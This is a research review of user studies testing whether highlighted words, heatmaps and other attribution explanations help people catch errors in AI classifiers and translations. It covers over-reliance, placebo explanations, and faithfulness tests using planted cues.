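A finer breakdown of that task uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of accepted papers that were relevant) with recall (the share of relevant papers that people accepted). On abstracts with actively misleading highlights, the score was between 0.18 and 0.55, depending on the condition, compared with 0.72 for plain text. Some of that gap may be because the abstracts that had misleading highlights were harder to judge in the first place.

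A time saving alone doesn't show that the right words are highlighted. Workers with useful highlights were significantly faster than workers with plain text on two of the three tasks, but on the social technology task the fastest workers were those whose highlights were never useful. Ramírez and colleagues think these workers learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere in the text. That could explain why useless highlights didn't slow them down, but workers with plain text could also look wherever they liked, and they took 14 seconds longer. Highlights may encourage people to skim.

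Highlights saved the most time in a second experiment, which used only long abstracts from the social technology task. Useful highlights appeared on 83% of them. When workers saw six abstracts per page, highlights cut the median time per decision by 44%, from 23.43 to 13.09 seconds. When workers saw three per page in a longer job, highlights cut it by 34%. Median accuracy was 67% with and without highlights in both versions.

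The 44% figure may be too high, because the two groups had different dropout rates. Only 23% of workers who were offered six plain abstracts per page went on to do the task, compared with 41% of those offered highlighted ones. Ramírez and colleagues acknowledge that the plain-text group may have had more committed workers as a result, which would affect the comparison of accuracy. It would also affect the comparison of times, since committed workers probably read more slowly. Still, the difference in dropout rates is itself evidence that highlights made the work look easier.

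The third experiment used highlights made by software instead of people. Two programs picked out the sentence that best summarised the text, and a third, built for question answering, picked out the passage most likely to answer the worker's question. The researchers judged between 18% and 62% of the highlights useful, depending on the program and the task. None of the programs improved the accuracy of the 1,035 workers. On the social technology task, every program saved time, including the one with only 18% of its highlights judged useful.

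The question-answering program had the opposite fault to Carton and colleagues' classifier. It always marked a passage, even in papers unrelated to the question, so irrelevant papers appeared to contain evidence.

Current language models would surely choose better passages than this 2019 software. The first experiment is therefore better evidence of what highlights could achieve today, because people chose and checked its highlights and accuracy still did not improve. One hint of a benefit over longer sessions is that workers with highlights made fewer mistakes as they progressed through the task, whereas workers with plain text did not.

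### Professional moderators

Crowd workers may have little reason to use highlights well. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with coloured and labelled passages. In "immigrants are parasites", for instance, the labels identify the first word as the target and the other two as a dehumanising comparison. Another third came with a general description of the rule the post had supposedly broken, and the rest had no explanation.

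The labelled passages saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, while the general descriptions saved no time. Neither changed accuracy significantly, even on posts where the researchers had deliberately attached a wrong explanation. Nine moderators became significantly faster with the labelled passages, three became slower, and the rest did not change. After the experiment, 84% of the moderators said they preferred the labelled passages.

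The moderators were not strictly blind, since a label such as "dehumanising comparison" implies that the text is objectionable. Human annotators, not a model, wrote the labels because the best available software produced poor ones, and the researchers set the share of correct explanations at 80%. They measured accuracy against the earlier judgements of crowd workers, so a professional moderator who rightly disagreed with the crowd would have been marked wrong. The study is good evidence that highlights can speed up experienced people a little, and weaker evidence that they leave accuracy unchanged.

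### Highlights that come close to the answer

In a few studies, people who couldn't see the model's answer did considerably better with highlights, and in each study the highlights showed more than which words to look at. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), participants took a short training course on fake hotel reviews and then judged whether new reviews were genuine, with 80 people in each condition. Highlights in shades of one colour did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text (p = 0.67). When the researchers used green for words associated with genuine reviews and red for words associated with fake ones, accuracy rose from about 60% to about 70%.

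The classifier reached its answer by adding up the weights of the words in the review, and it was right 86% of the time. A reader who saw more red than green could guess that it had answered "deceptive", even though the answer was hidden. Printing the classifier's answer next to the two-colour highlights brought no significant further gain, as one would expect if the colours had already largely revealed it.

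The highlights in *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) gave readers information that they could not get from the text alone. The tool helps people recognise machine-written text by showing how predictable each word is to a language model. A word is green if it is among the model's ten most likely choices at that point, yellow if it is in the top hundred, red if it is in the top thousand, and purple otherwise. Text from the language models of the time was mostly green and yellow because those models tended to choose likely words, while people used surprising ones more often.

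In a test with 35 students, accuracy at telling machine-written texts from human ones rose from 54.2% on plain texts to 72.3% on coloured ones. Calling every text machine-written would have scored 60%, since three in five were. All the students saw the plain texts first and then had a brief tutorial, so practice may account for some of the gain. The machine-written texts came from GPT-2 and an automated news-writing system, so the result is weak evidence of how well the colours would work on the output of current models.

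### Differences between translations

The most encouraging result for highlights as a reading aid comes from translation. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) wanted to help bilingual people notice where a translation departs from the original. In one example, an English sentence calls a song a "national anthem" where the French has "chant patriotique" (patriotic song).

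Their method uses a model to score how closely two sentences in different languages agree in meaning. The software matches up phrases across the two sentences, then deletes one matched pair at a time and rescores the rest. If deleting "national anthem" and "chant patriotique" raises the score a lot, that pair was probably a source of the disagreement. The software highlights the pair whose deletion leaves the highest score, with an adjustment that favours short phrases. It then removes that pair and repeats the search until the remaining text counts as equivalent or no deletion improves the score.

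This method applies occlusion to two texts at once, and matching the phrases seems essential. On English sentences where people had marked the differences, its highlights scored an F1 of 0.62 against the human marks. LIME and SHAP, which score words one by one, both reached 0.41, slightly worse than random highlights at 0.43.

In the first of two experiments, participants decided whether sentence pairs differed in meaning. The experiment used 50 English-French and 50 English-Spanish pairs, and the researchers had introduced a subtle difference into 15 pairs in each set. Participants with highlights had higher precision, recall and F1 for both language pairs. They also agreed more with one another. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.51 to 0.66 for French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for Spanish.

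Each language pair had only 12 participants, six with highlights and six without. Briakou and colleagues also set the significance level at 0.1, twice the usual 0.05, so a useless tool would pass any one comparison about one time in ten. They calculated significance by resampling individual judgements, which treats 25 answers from one person almost as if 25 people had given them. One or two unusually careful readers could account for much of the difference. The results are all in the same direction, but on their own they are only suggestive.

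The second experiment is more convincing. It had 40 participants, used the conventional significance level of 0.05, and concerned serious errors in English translations of Portuguese. Of the 50 translations, 30 were sound. Ten came from an existing test set and mostly contained obvious errors, such as a whole invented phrase. The researchers reversed the meaning of the other ten by changing a word or two, for example from "benefits" to "harms".

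People with highlights found significantly more of the serious errors overall. The gain came from errors that reversed the meaning, which people without highlights often missed. Highlights did not significantly affect precision or the detection of conspicuous errors, which people generally noticed anyway.

These highlights probably succeeded because they mark what the reviewer has to judge. Someone who sees "national anthem" and "chant patriotique" in the same colour can decide whether they mean the same thing, because the software has already done the difficult part, which was finding them. In Carton and colleagues' task, reviewers could easily find the offensive words, but the judgement that followed was hard. Judging fake hotel reviews is hard too, because looking more closely at the word "Chicago" can't settle whether the writer stayed at the hotel.

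Carton and colleagues sought out their classifier's mistakes, whereas Briakou and colleagues started with translations that their model had already judged equivalent and altered some of them. This selection ensured that the model was right about most of the sound translations. In ordinary use it would raise more false alarms, and some participants complained of too many even in the experiment. Others worried that relying on the highlights would make them less alert to errors in unmarked text.

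### Professional translators

A later study with professional translators found a similar benefit for serious errors, but little sign that highlights sped up the work. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked on plain text, and the others saw likely errors highlighted. The highlights came from a model trained to detect translation errors, from the translation system's own uncertainty, or from three other professionals who had already corrected the same texts. The professionals' highlights were meant to show the best that highlighting could achieve.

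The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as negated statements and altered numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them than translators without. Broader ratings of translation quality differed only slightly. Only six translators, three per language, worked with each kind of highlight, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

No kind of highlight made people consistently faster. On medical texts, two thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them, and some took twice as long, perhaps because the highlights led them to check technical terms. The same proportion were faster on social media posts, where errors of style are quick to fix.

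The highlights also affected how much people edited. Those translating into Italian edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while those translating into Dutch edited about a third less. More editing doesn't necessarily mean better checking. In *CARE* (2026), a small trial, three of the paper's co-authors, all clinicians, corrected medical summaries. They fixed 56% of the false sentences with warning marks and 47% without, but edited marked and unmarked sentences at similar rates.

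Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the count of planted errors suggests otherwise. Even those whose highlights were based on other professionals' corrections generally did not find them useful. Some had noticed errors that were not highlighted, and decided to ignore the colours and check every sentence themselves.

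## Catching errors when the model's answer is shown

In practice, reviewers usually know what the model has decided. Seeing its answer together with highlights often makes them more accurate, but so would deferring more often to a model that is usually right. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, increased deference explains almost all of the gain in accuracy.

### Accuracy from following the model more often

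Lai and Tan had 80 crowd workers in each condition, and each worker judged 20 reviews. The table shows how often the workers were right. The classifier alone was right 87% of the time.

| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| Answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Answer and highlights in graded shades | 72.5% |
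| Answer and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan suspect that the small gain from showing highlights without the model's answer came from the three practice reviews. One of these was a fake review in which the word "my" was highlighted many times, and one worker reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

When workers could see the answer, highlights raised accuracy by 10.6 points. To find out how much of this reflects better checking, suppose that someone follows the classifier on a share *t* of reviews but has no idea which of its answers are wrong. This person is right after following a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one, so the expected accuracy is

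0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*).

Workers with highlights followed the classifier 78.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213, or about 71%, and the workers actually scored 72.5%. Following the classifier equally often whether it was right or wrong would therefore have produced about 20 of the 21 points they gained over unaided workers.

The formula simplifies to 0.13 + 0.74*t*, so each percentage point increase in how often someone follows the model raises accuracy by about three quarters of a point. It also raises the missed-error rate by a full point, because someone who follows the model indiscriminately accepts wrong answers as often as right ones.

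| Share of answers followed | Expected accuracy | Missed-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 66% | 62% | 66% |
| 79% | 71% | 79% |
| 100% | 87% | 100% |

Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, make the same point about AI advice in general.

The missed-error rate in the real experiment follows from the published figures. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that workers accepted. Correct answers that they accepted made up 0.787 − 0.13*w* of all reviews, and wrong answers that they rejected made up 0.13(1 − *w*). These add up to the accuracy of 0.725, so *w* is about 0.74. Workers with highlights thus accepted roughly 74% of the classifier's wrong answers and 79% of its correct ones, a difference that Lai and Tan found was not statistically significant.

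People can follow a model's answers often and still check them well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the same rate of following can produce very different accuracy, depending on which answers people reject. Lai and Tan's workers rejected 21.3% of the classifier's answers. They would have been 92% accurate if these had included all the wrong answers, and 66% accurate if they had included none of them. Their actual accuracy of 72.5% is close to what they would have got by rejecting the same number at random.

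Workers who saw random highlights also followed the classifier significantly more often (73.4% of the time) than workers who saw only its answer. Workers who saw real highlights followed it even more often (78.7%, p < 0.001), and Lai and Tan conclude that people got useful information from the highlights beyond a placebo effect. The result shows that real highlights are more persuasive than random ones, but it is doubtful that they are more informative, because people who saw them were not reliably better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

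Workers who read a false statement that the classifier was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, followed it more and scored higher than workers who read nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the classifier was correct "5 out of 10 times".

The workers would have scored highest by accepting every answer, but then a reviewer would have served no purpose.

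### When people are as accurate as the model

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight earlier results with the same limitation, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and house prices. In each case, people did better with the AI's help, but the AI alone did better still. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

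The study used three tasks. In two of them, crowd workers decided whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative. In the third, workers answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people without help scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

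The researchers recruited 1,626 workers, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening and finished the task. Workers learned after each item whether they were right. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by accepting every answer.

Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence percentage, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often the AI was right. Some also saw explanations. On the reviews, LIME highlighted words that supported the answer, and in some conditions a second colour marked words that supported the opposite answer. On the LSAT questions, the explanations were short written arguments, because coloured words could not show that two statements contradict each other.

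In the main study, people were right about the beer reviews 82% of the time without help and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When highlights for the AI's answer were added, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either.

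Bansal and colleagues then separated the items the AI got right from those it got wrong. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. They accepted more of its advice in both cases, as in Lai and Tan's experiment, but their overall accuracy did not rise. Lai and Tan's workers lost little by deferring to the classifier because their own guesses were no better than chance, whereas the people in this study were right about as often as the AI.

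The finding about wrong advice is based on few items. The AI was wrong on only eight of the beer reviews and seven of the LSAT questions, and everyone doing a task saw the same ones. A hundred people per condition give a precise estimate for those errors, but other errors might be easier or harder to catch.

The book review results show that the effect of highlights depends on which errors the AI makes. In that task, highlights for the AI's answer *improved* people's accuracy on its errors by about 5% compared with showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people who had judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions.

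### Highlighting both sides when the model is unsure

The pilot study on beer reviews suggested that highlighting the evidence for both "positive" and "negative", in different colours, can reduce over-reliance. A reader who sees only the evidence for "positive" may stop after a highlighted opening sentence and miss a negative ending. People made fewer such mistakes when both were highlighted, but they did a little worse on the reviews that the AI had got right.

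Bansal and colleagues tried to get the benefit without the drawback by using what they call adaptive explanations. The software highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and the evidence for both answers when it was less confident. In one case, the AI wrongly called a book review positive with 62.7% confidence, so the software marked the review's most positive and most negative sentences in the colours of the "positive" and "negative" buttons.

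The researchers set the threshold at the AI's median confidence, about 89% for both kinds of review, so that 25 reviews fell on each side. The AI was wrong on seven of the reviews below the threshold and one of those above it.

People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended. But their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the answer and its confidence, on the beer reviews (p = 0.31), the book reviews (p = 0.28) or the LSAT questions (p = 0.87). On the reviews, the researchers also tried phrases that one of them had picked by hand, but these did not significantly improve on LIME's highlights.

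General scepticism was not enough because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews where it was less confident. Someone who rejected four more of those answers at random would reject about three correct answers and one wrong one. To benefit from the second colour, people had to work out which answers were wrong, and seeing evidence on both sides did not necessarily show them. For the AI's one confident error, they saw only highlights that supported it.

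### Random and irrelevant heatmaps

Other researchers have used placebos to test explanations of images and tables. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most also saw a model's guess, and some saw a heatmap made with integrated gradients. The real heatmaps mostly marked the eyes, mouth and lines on the face. A second kind came from a different model, trained to rely partly on the brightness of the background. A third kind was random and marked areas around the edge of the picture. The model's guesses were the same in every condition, so any difference between the groups would be due to the heatmaps.

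| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and real heatmap | 8.0 |
| Guess and heatmap from the background model | 8.5 |
| Guess and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Guess from "Pat", a robot described as imperfect | 8.0 |

The model's guess helped, but no heatmap significantly changed accuracy compared with the guess alone. The study had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year. People who saw a robot called Pat next to each guess did as well as those with real heatmaps. (Asking for a first guess before showing the model's did not help, with an average error of 8.5 years.)

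Participants did not stay significantly further from the model's guess when they saw random heatmaps, although these should have been a warning, since a patch of wall reveals nothing about a person's age. On a seven-point scale of how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, they gave the random ones 4.7 and the real ones 5.4. One participant noticed that the model had done badly at finding the face but went along with its guesses because the ages sounded about right. The study measured trust less precisely than accuracy, so random heatmaps may still have reduced trust somewhat.

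*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used a task closer to checking a model's work. Its 320 participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and said whether the label was right. About two thirds of the labels were wrong. Half of those errors came from photographs the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier. One group judged labels for everyday objects and animals, and another judged labels for dog breeds.

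| What participants saw with the label and confidence | Objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs with the same label | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation are attribution methods for images. The unrelated heatmap came from software that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier, so it served as a plausible-looking placebo. Accuracy on objects and animals did not differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap. On dog breeds, people with Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people with no heatmap.

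Heatmaps look better when the results are weighted by how often each kind of unaltered photograph occurs in the full collection. After weighting, accuracy on objects and animals was about 85% with the classifier's confidence alone and roughly 87–89% with heatmaps. But accuracy with the unrelated heatmap was also in that range, so the gain may have come from drawing attention to the main object, which software could do without any information about the classifier.

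The real heatmaps usually marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. In one photograph, the classifier mislabeled a bee eater as a lorikeet, and the heatmap marked the bird. The reviewer already knew where the bird was but needed to know what a lorikeet looks like, which photographs of other lorikeets showed. Example photographs were less useful for dogs, because two breeds can look almost identical to someone who doesn't know them.

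*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) also found that examples worked better than feature-based explanations. When the AI was wrong, people shown feature-based explanations were less accurate than people without AI, while people shown examples were about as accurate as they had been on their own.

A placebo can also show that the usual 50% benchmark is wrong. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) had 796 crowd workers compare pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and choose the one that would be more accurate in the real world. This task differs from checking a single answer. Bar charts showed how much weight each model gave to features such as the number of bedrooms, but in the placebo condition the weights were random.

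Workers shown random weights as a placebo chose correctly 54.8% of the time. Those shown the real weights of two simple kinds of model scored 50.9% and 54.2%, and those shown SHAP explanations of a more complex model scored 61.6%. Workers with SHAP did best on listings with extra features, scoring 69.5%, almost 20 points better than guessing. Workers with random weights scored 60.2% on the same listings, which cuts the apparent benefit of SHAP by about half. Dinu and colleagues suspect that workers chose the model with the lower error on the screen, even though the instructions had warned against this. That rule would have been right in six out of ten comparisons on these listings. On listings without the extra features, workers with SHAP scored only three points higher than those with random weights.

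Placebo explanations may also make people more confident. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), people judged how large a model's error was with no explanation, a matching written explanation, or a mismatched one taken from a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with a matching one and 45.8% with a mismatched one, and none of these differences was significant. Confidence rose slightly with matching explanations (p = 0.002) and almost as much with mismatched ones, but the second increase just missed significance (p = 0.051).

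### How reviewers use highlighted sentences

Highlights can speed up checking or slow it down. In Carton and colleagues' toxicity experiment, people who could see the model's answer worked faster when they also had highlights, but two later studies found the opposite. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's response praised a student effectively. GPT-4 had also judged each response and, in some conditions, highlighted the parts it rated as good. Participants judged 20 responses in each condition, including four that GPT-4 had judged incorrectly.

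| | Tutors, answer only | Tutors, with highlights | Others, answer only | Others, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 70.7% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| Missed-error rate | 66.0% | 65.4% | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| Seconds per response | 5.9 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 12.6 |

Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance, but people took almost twice as long to judge responses with them. They needed only six or seven seconds per response without highlights, so highlights could save little reading time. Written reasons from GPT-4 also slowed people down and significantly increased over-reliance.

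The tutors' training did not make them more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong answers than the other participants but rejected more correct ones. GPT-4 made four errors in each condition, and three of them were rejections of good responses. It may have highlighted little in those responses, which would have left reviewers with no highlighted evidence against its answer.

People also use highlights for different purposes. Among the workers in Bansal and colleagues' study who mentioned using the highlights on beer or book reviews, about 30% said they used them to read faster, and 17% to check the AI's reasoning.

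Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, interviewed 30 people, mostly graduate students, about how they had checked a classifier's work. The classifier had assigned medical articles to topics such as mortality or surgery, and half of the assignments were right. Participants read each article's title and abstract and decided whether the topic was right. They judged 12 articles on a plain page and 12 on a page that showed the classifier's confidence and let them highlight the sentences that most influenced its prediction.

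Accuracy was 63.1% with these aids and 60.0% without them, not a significant difference. The missed-error rate, calculated from the published figures, was about 46% with the aids and 48% without, a difference of about five errors out of 180. Participants took longer with the aids (120 seconds per article against 105), and their average confidence rose from 3.7 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale. Highlights and confidence values always appeared together, so the study can't separate their effects.

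The interviews suggest that people tried to use the highlights for checking. Of the 30 participants, 25 said they used highlighted sentences to question the classifier's prediction, and 23 used them to double-check a decision they had already made. For 16, the highlights affected what they read first, how carefully they read it or whether they read the rest. Some people also learned about the subject from the highlights. One participant noticed that "plasma" kept appearing in highlighted sentences and learned to treat it as a sign that an article was about hematology.

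Ten participants said that mistakes in the highlights or confidence values had reduced their trust, and one stopped using the aids after noticing obvious errors. Highlights are supposed to help by raising this kind of suspicion, but they can be a poor indicator of whether the answer is wrong. Two participants ignored the highlights whenever the classifier's confidence was low, although the highlighted sentences could still have been the most relevant ones in the article.

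Some participants accepted wrong predictions because they saw high confidence and the expected keywords in highlighted sentences, and did not check whether the keywords referred to the article's main subject. The classifier could not make this distinction either, because it treated each text as a collection of separate words. Its highlights therefore directed readers to the same words that had caused the error. Readers who looked at the whole highlighted sentence could sometimes see the mistake, for example when it mentioned the topic only as a subject for future research.

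## Whether highlights show the model's real reasons, and how people read them

Highlights can mislead a reviewer in two ways. The attribution method may mark words that had little influence on the model's answer, which makes the highlight unfaithful. The reviewer may also misread a faithful highlight, for example by discounting a marked word that seems irrelevant. A better attribution method would fix only the first problem.

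A highlight can show the model's real reasons and still look wrong to a reader. For *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, a study of prior beliefs, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) trained a model to take the last word of a question and give its first occurrence in a passage as the answer. Asked "Which river flows through Paris?" about a passage that begins "Paris grew up on the banks of the Seine", the model would answer "Paris". A faithful highlight would mark "Paris" in both the question and the passage, which would look like a software fault. Highlighting "the banks of the Seine" would look sensible, but it would falsely suggest that the model had understood the question and made a mistake.

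### Testing a method against a known reason

The usual tests of faithfulness remove words from the text. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) describes two measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's answer changes when the highlighted words are deleted, and sufficiency is how much it changes when only those words remain. With either measure, the answer may change only because text with missing words is unlike the model's training data. There is also no record of the model's true reasons to compare the highlights with.

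Researchers get around this problem by training a model to rely on a feature they chose. Suppose a researcher adds the meaningless word "zorp" to many negative film reviews and to no positive ones, then trains a classifier on them. To confirm that the classifier relies on "zorp", she adds the word to reviews it classifies as positive and counts how many it then classifies as negative. She then runs an attribution method on reviews that contain "zorp" and checks whether it ranks the word first. She also needs to run the method on a second classifier, trained on reviews without "zorp", to check that the word gets a low score.

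Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with images. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it made the model assign more than 85% of other images to that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10%. Then they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the cue, using a visual similarity score where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high.

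Across four gradient-based attribution methods, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag, but only from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. On dog photographs with a tag, the heatmaps scored 0.71–0.88 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.73–0.81 for the control model, which ignored it. A heatmap that marked the tag in these photographs was therefore almost no evidence that the model used it. The difference was larger on the hand X-rays, where the heatmaps scored 0.65–0.81 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.46–0.61 for the control.

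According to Adebayo and colleagues, Bastings and others ran a similar test on text classifiers in a 2021 study and found that whether a method worked depended on the task and the planted cue. If so, a developer can't rely on a general ranking of methods and would have to plant a cue in their own task to find out which method works there.

### Which passage a language model used

When a language model answers a question from a document, users may want to know whether it used the document or its memory. Sun and colleagues built cases in which the answer shows which one it used. For example, a model that has learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport receives a passage that places the club's headquarters in Ankara. If it answers "Ankara", it used the passage. In another version, the model receives two passages, one naming Ankara and the other Calgary, and its answer shows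 which passage it used.

The researchers tested occlusion, integrated gradients, attention and their own method, MechLight, on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Language models compute attention in many units called attention heads. MechLight searches for the head that does most to favour the model's answer over the rival answer, then highlights the tokens to which that head gives most weight.

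The researchers measured how informative the highlights were by calculating how much the five highest scores reduced uncertainty about the source of the answer, with 100% meaning that no uncertainty remained. When a single passage contradicted the model's memory, occlusion typically reduced uncertainty by about 20%, MechLight by about 17%, and integrated gradients and attention by about 9% each. With two passages, occlusion reduced it by about 18% and MechLight by about 25%, the largest reduction in either case.

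Integrated gradients did better at finding the answer word. When the model had used a single contradictory passage, the method typically ranked a word like "Ankara" about third, almost as high as MechLight did. A method can therefore pick out the right word in a passage and still give little indication of whether the model used that passage.

All four methods were also biased by position when the passages were long. Occlusion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, and the two attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one, even after the researchers swapped the passages. A reviewer who used such highlights to check an answer could end up reading the wrong document. Sun and colleagues also inspected 200 cases in which the highlights had missed the answer word. In these cases, the highlights were often on "The" or punctuation, on words next to the answer, or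 on question words such as "who".

MechLight's lead may not carry over to ordinary use, because the method requires the rival answer as input, and the researchers supplied it. The test also covers only cases where users need highlights least, since anyone who reads the answer "Ankara" can see that it came from the passage. Highlights would be more useful when the model's memory and the passage agree, but then nobody knows which one the model used, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this. Their models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. Still, a short answer copied from one passage ought to be an easy case, so these results are discouraging for longer answers that draw on several sources.

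### Attributions as a signal for software

An attribution can be useful even if no one looks at it. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, used attributions to automatically detect biased decisions by hate speech classifiers. A fair classifier should treat a comment about black people like the same comment about white people. For each comment, the researchers recorded the attribution of the word that identified the group. They also replaced that word with one for another group and measured how much the model's confidence changed. If attributions can reveal bias, comments with a high attribution on the identity word should also show large changes in confidence.

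The two measures often agreed. For racial bias in a classifier built on BERT, their correlation was 0.62 with occlusion, and 0.66 when the researchers ignored the attribution's sign. For Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the best methods reached only 0.32, and a version of SHAP scored 0.02. Even the weaker correlation was enough to sort comments by how much swapping the group affected the model's confidence. Among 4,000 decisions by Qwen3-4B, the swap changed confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with the highest gradient-based attributions, and by 0.09 points in the other half.

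Wang and colleagues also asked two language models to judge whether each decision relied on bias. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of the 4,000 decisions, and these were less biased than the rest by the swapping measure. The larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, with an average change of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for those it did not flag. The attributions did better than either model, although current language models might be better judges than these two.

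This test somewhat favored occlusion, because deleting the identity word is much like replacing it. Anyone with a list of identity words could also skip the attributions and swap the words directly. The list needn't be complete, since detecting gender bias worked about as well with a handful of pronouns as with 222 words per gender. Measuring unfairness directly on a sample of comments was a more reliable way to choose the fairest of several models than comparing attributions.

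Faithfulness, as measured by removal tests, did not predict which methods would detect bias. With BERT, ordinary occlusion scored 13.16 on comprehensiveness, a removal test. The version that ignored the sign of each word's effect scored only 0.79 but was slightly better at detecting bias. Without the sign, the method can't distinguish words that support an answer from words that oppose it, so it does badly on the removal test. But an auditor looking for bias only needs to know that the identity word mattered.

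It is less clear whether people can use this signal. Wang and colleagues report that it can help human auditors, based on a small study of 48 comments in which annotators rated how far each decision seemed to depend on racial bias. All the annotators saw explanations, so the study compared kinds of explanation but didn't test whether having one is better than having none. Software has an advantage at this task because it checks the same word in every comment and compares exact numbers, whereas a reader has to notice a shade of colour on one word among many and may forget it by the next comment.

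### How people read the colours

Two studies tested whether people interpret the colours of highlighted words as intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences each from online reviews, with words in various shades of red. The workers believed that the shades came from a model that classified the reviews as positive or negative, but the researchers had assigned the shades at random. For each sentence, workers rated how important one word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shade was meant to show this importance, so nothing else about the word should have affected the rating.

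Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but they also rose with the length of a word up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. Words in short sentences got higher ratings, and so did strongly positive or negative words. The comments suggest that some workers relied on their own opinion of a word's importance instead of the highlighting. One could not see why a full stop highlighted in red would matter and rated it 3 despite the colour.

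The distortions were small. The F statistic, which measures how strongly the data support an effect, was 728.87 for colour and 4.18 for word length. The effect of word length is still fairly certain, because Schuff and colleagues found it again with 25 German speakers, who thought the model was checking facts, and with 60 English speakers, who saw real attributions from integrated gradients. They also showed the English speakers bar charts above the words, which give every word the same space whatever its length. The effect of length disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained.

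*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, a follow-up by Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), examined whether the colour of one word affects how important the next word seems. For instance, a dark "New" might make a pale "York" seem more important in "New York". The researchers analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours on sentences from Wikipedia and 36 who saw colours based on SHAP.

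With random colours, a darker word on the left made the rated word seem more important if the two formed a phrase. A darker neighbour on either side made the rated word seem less important if they didn't form a phrase. With SHAP colours, only the word on the right had a significant effect, and only within a phrase. All these effects were tiny, with F statistics of at most 1.50, compared with 580.89 for random colours and 18.85 for SHAP colours. Neighbouring words probably influence readers somewhat, but the direction of the effect varies too much across these results for a designer to correct for it.

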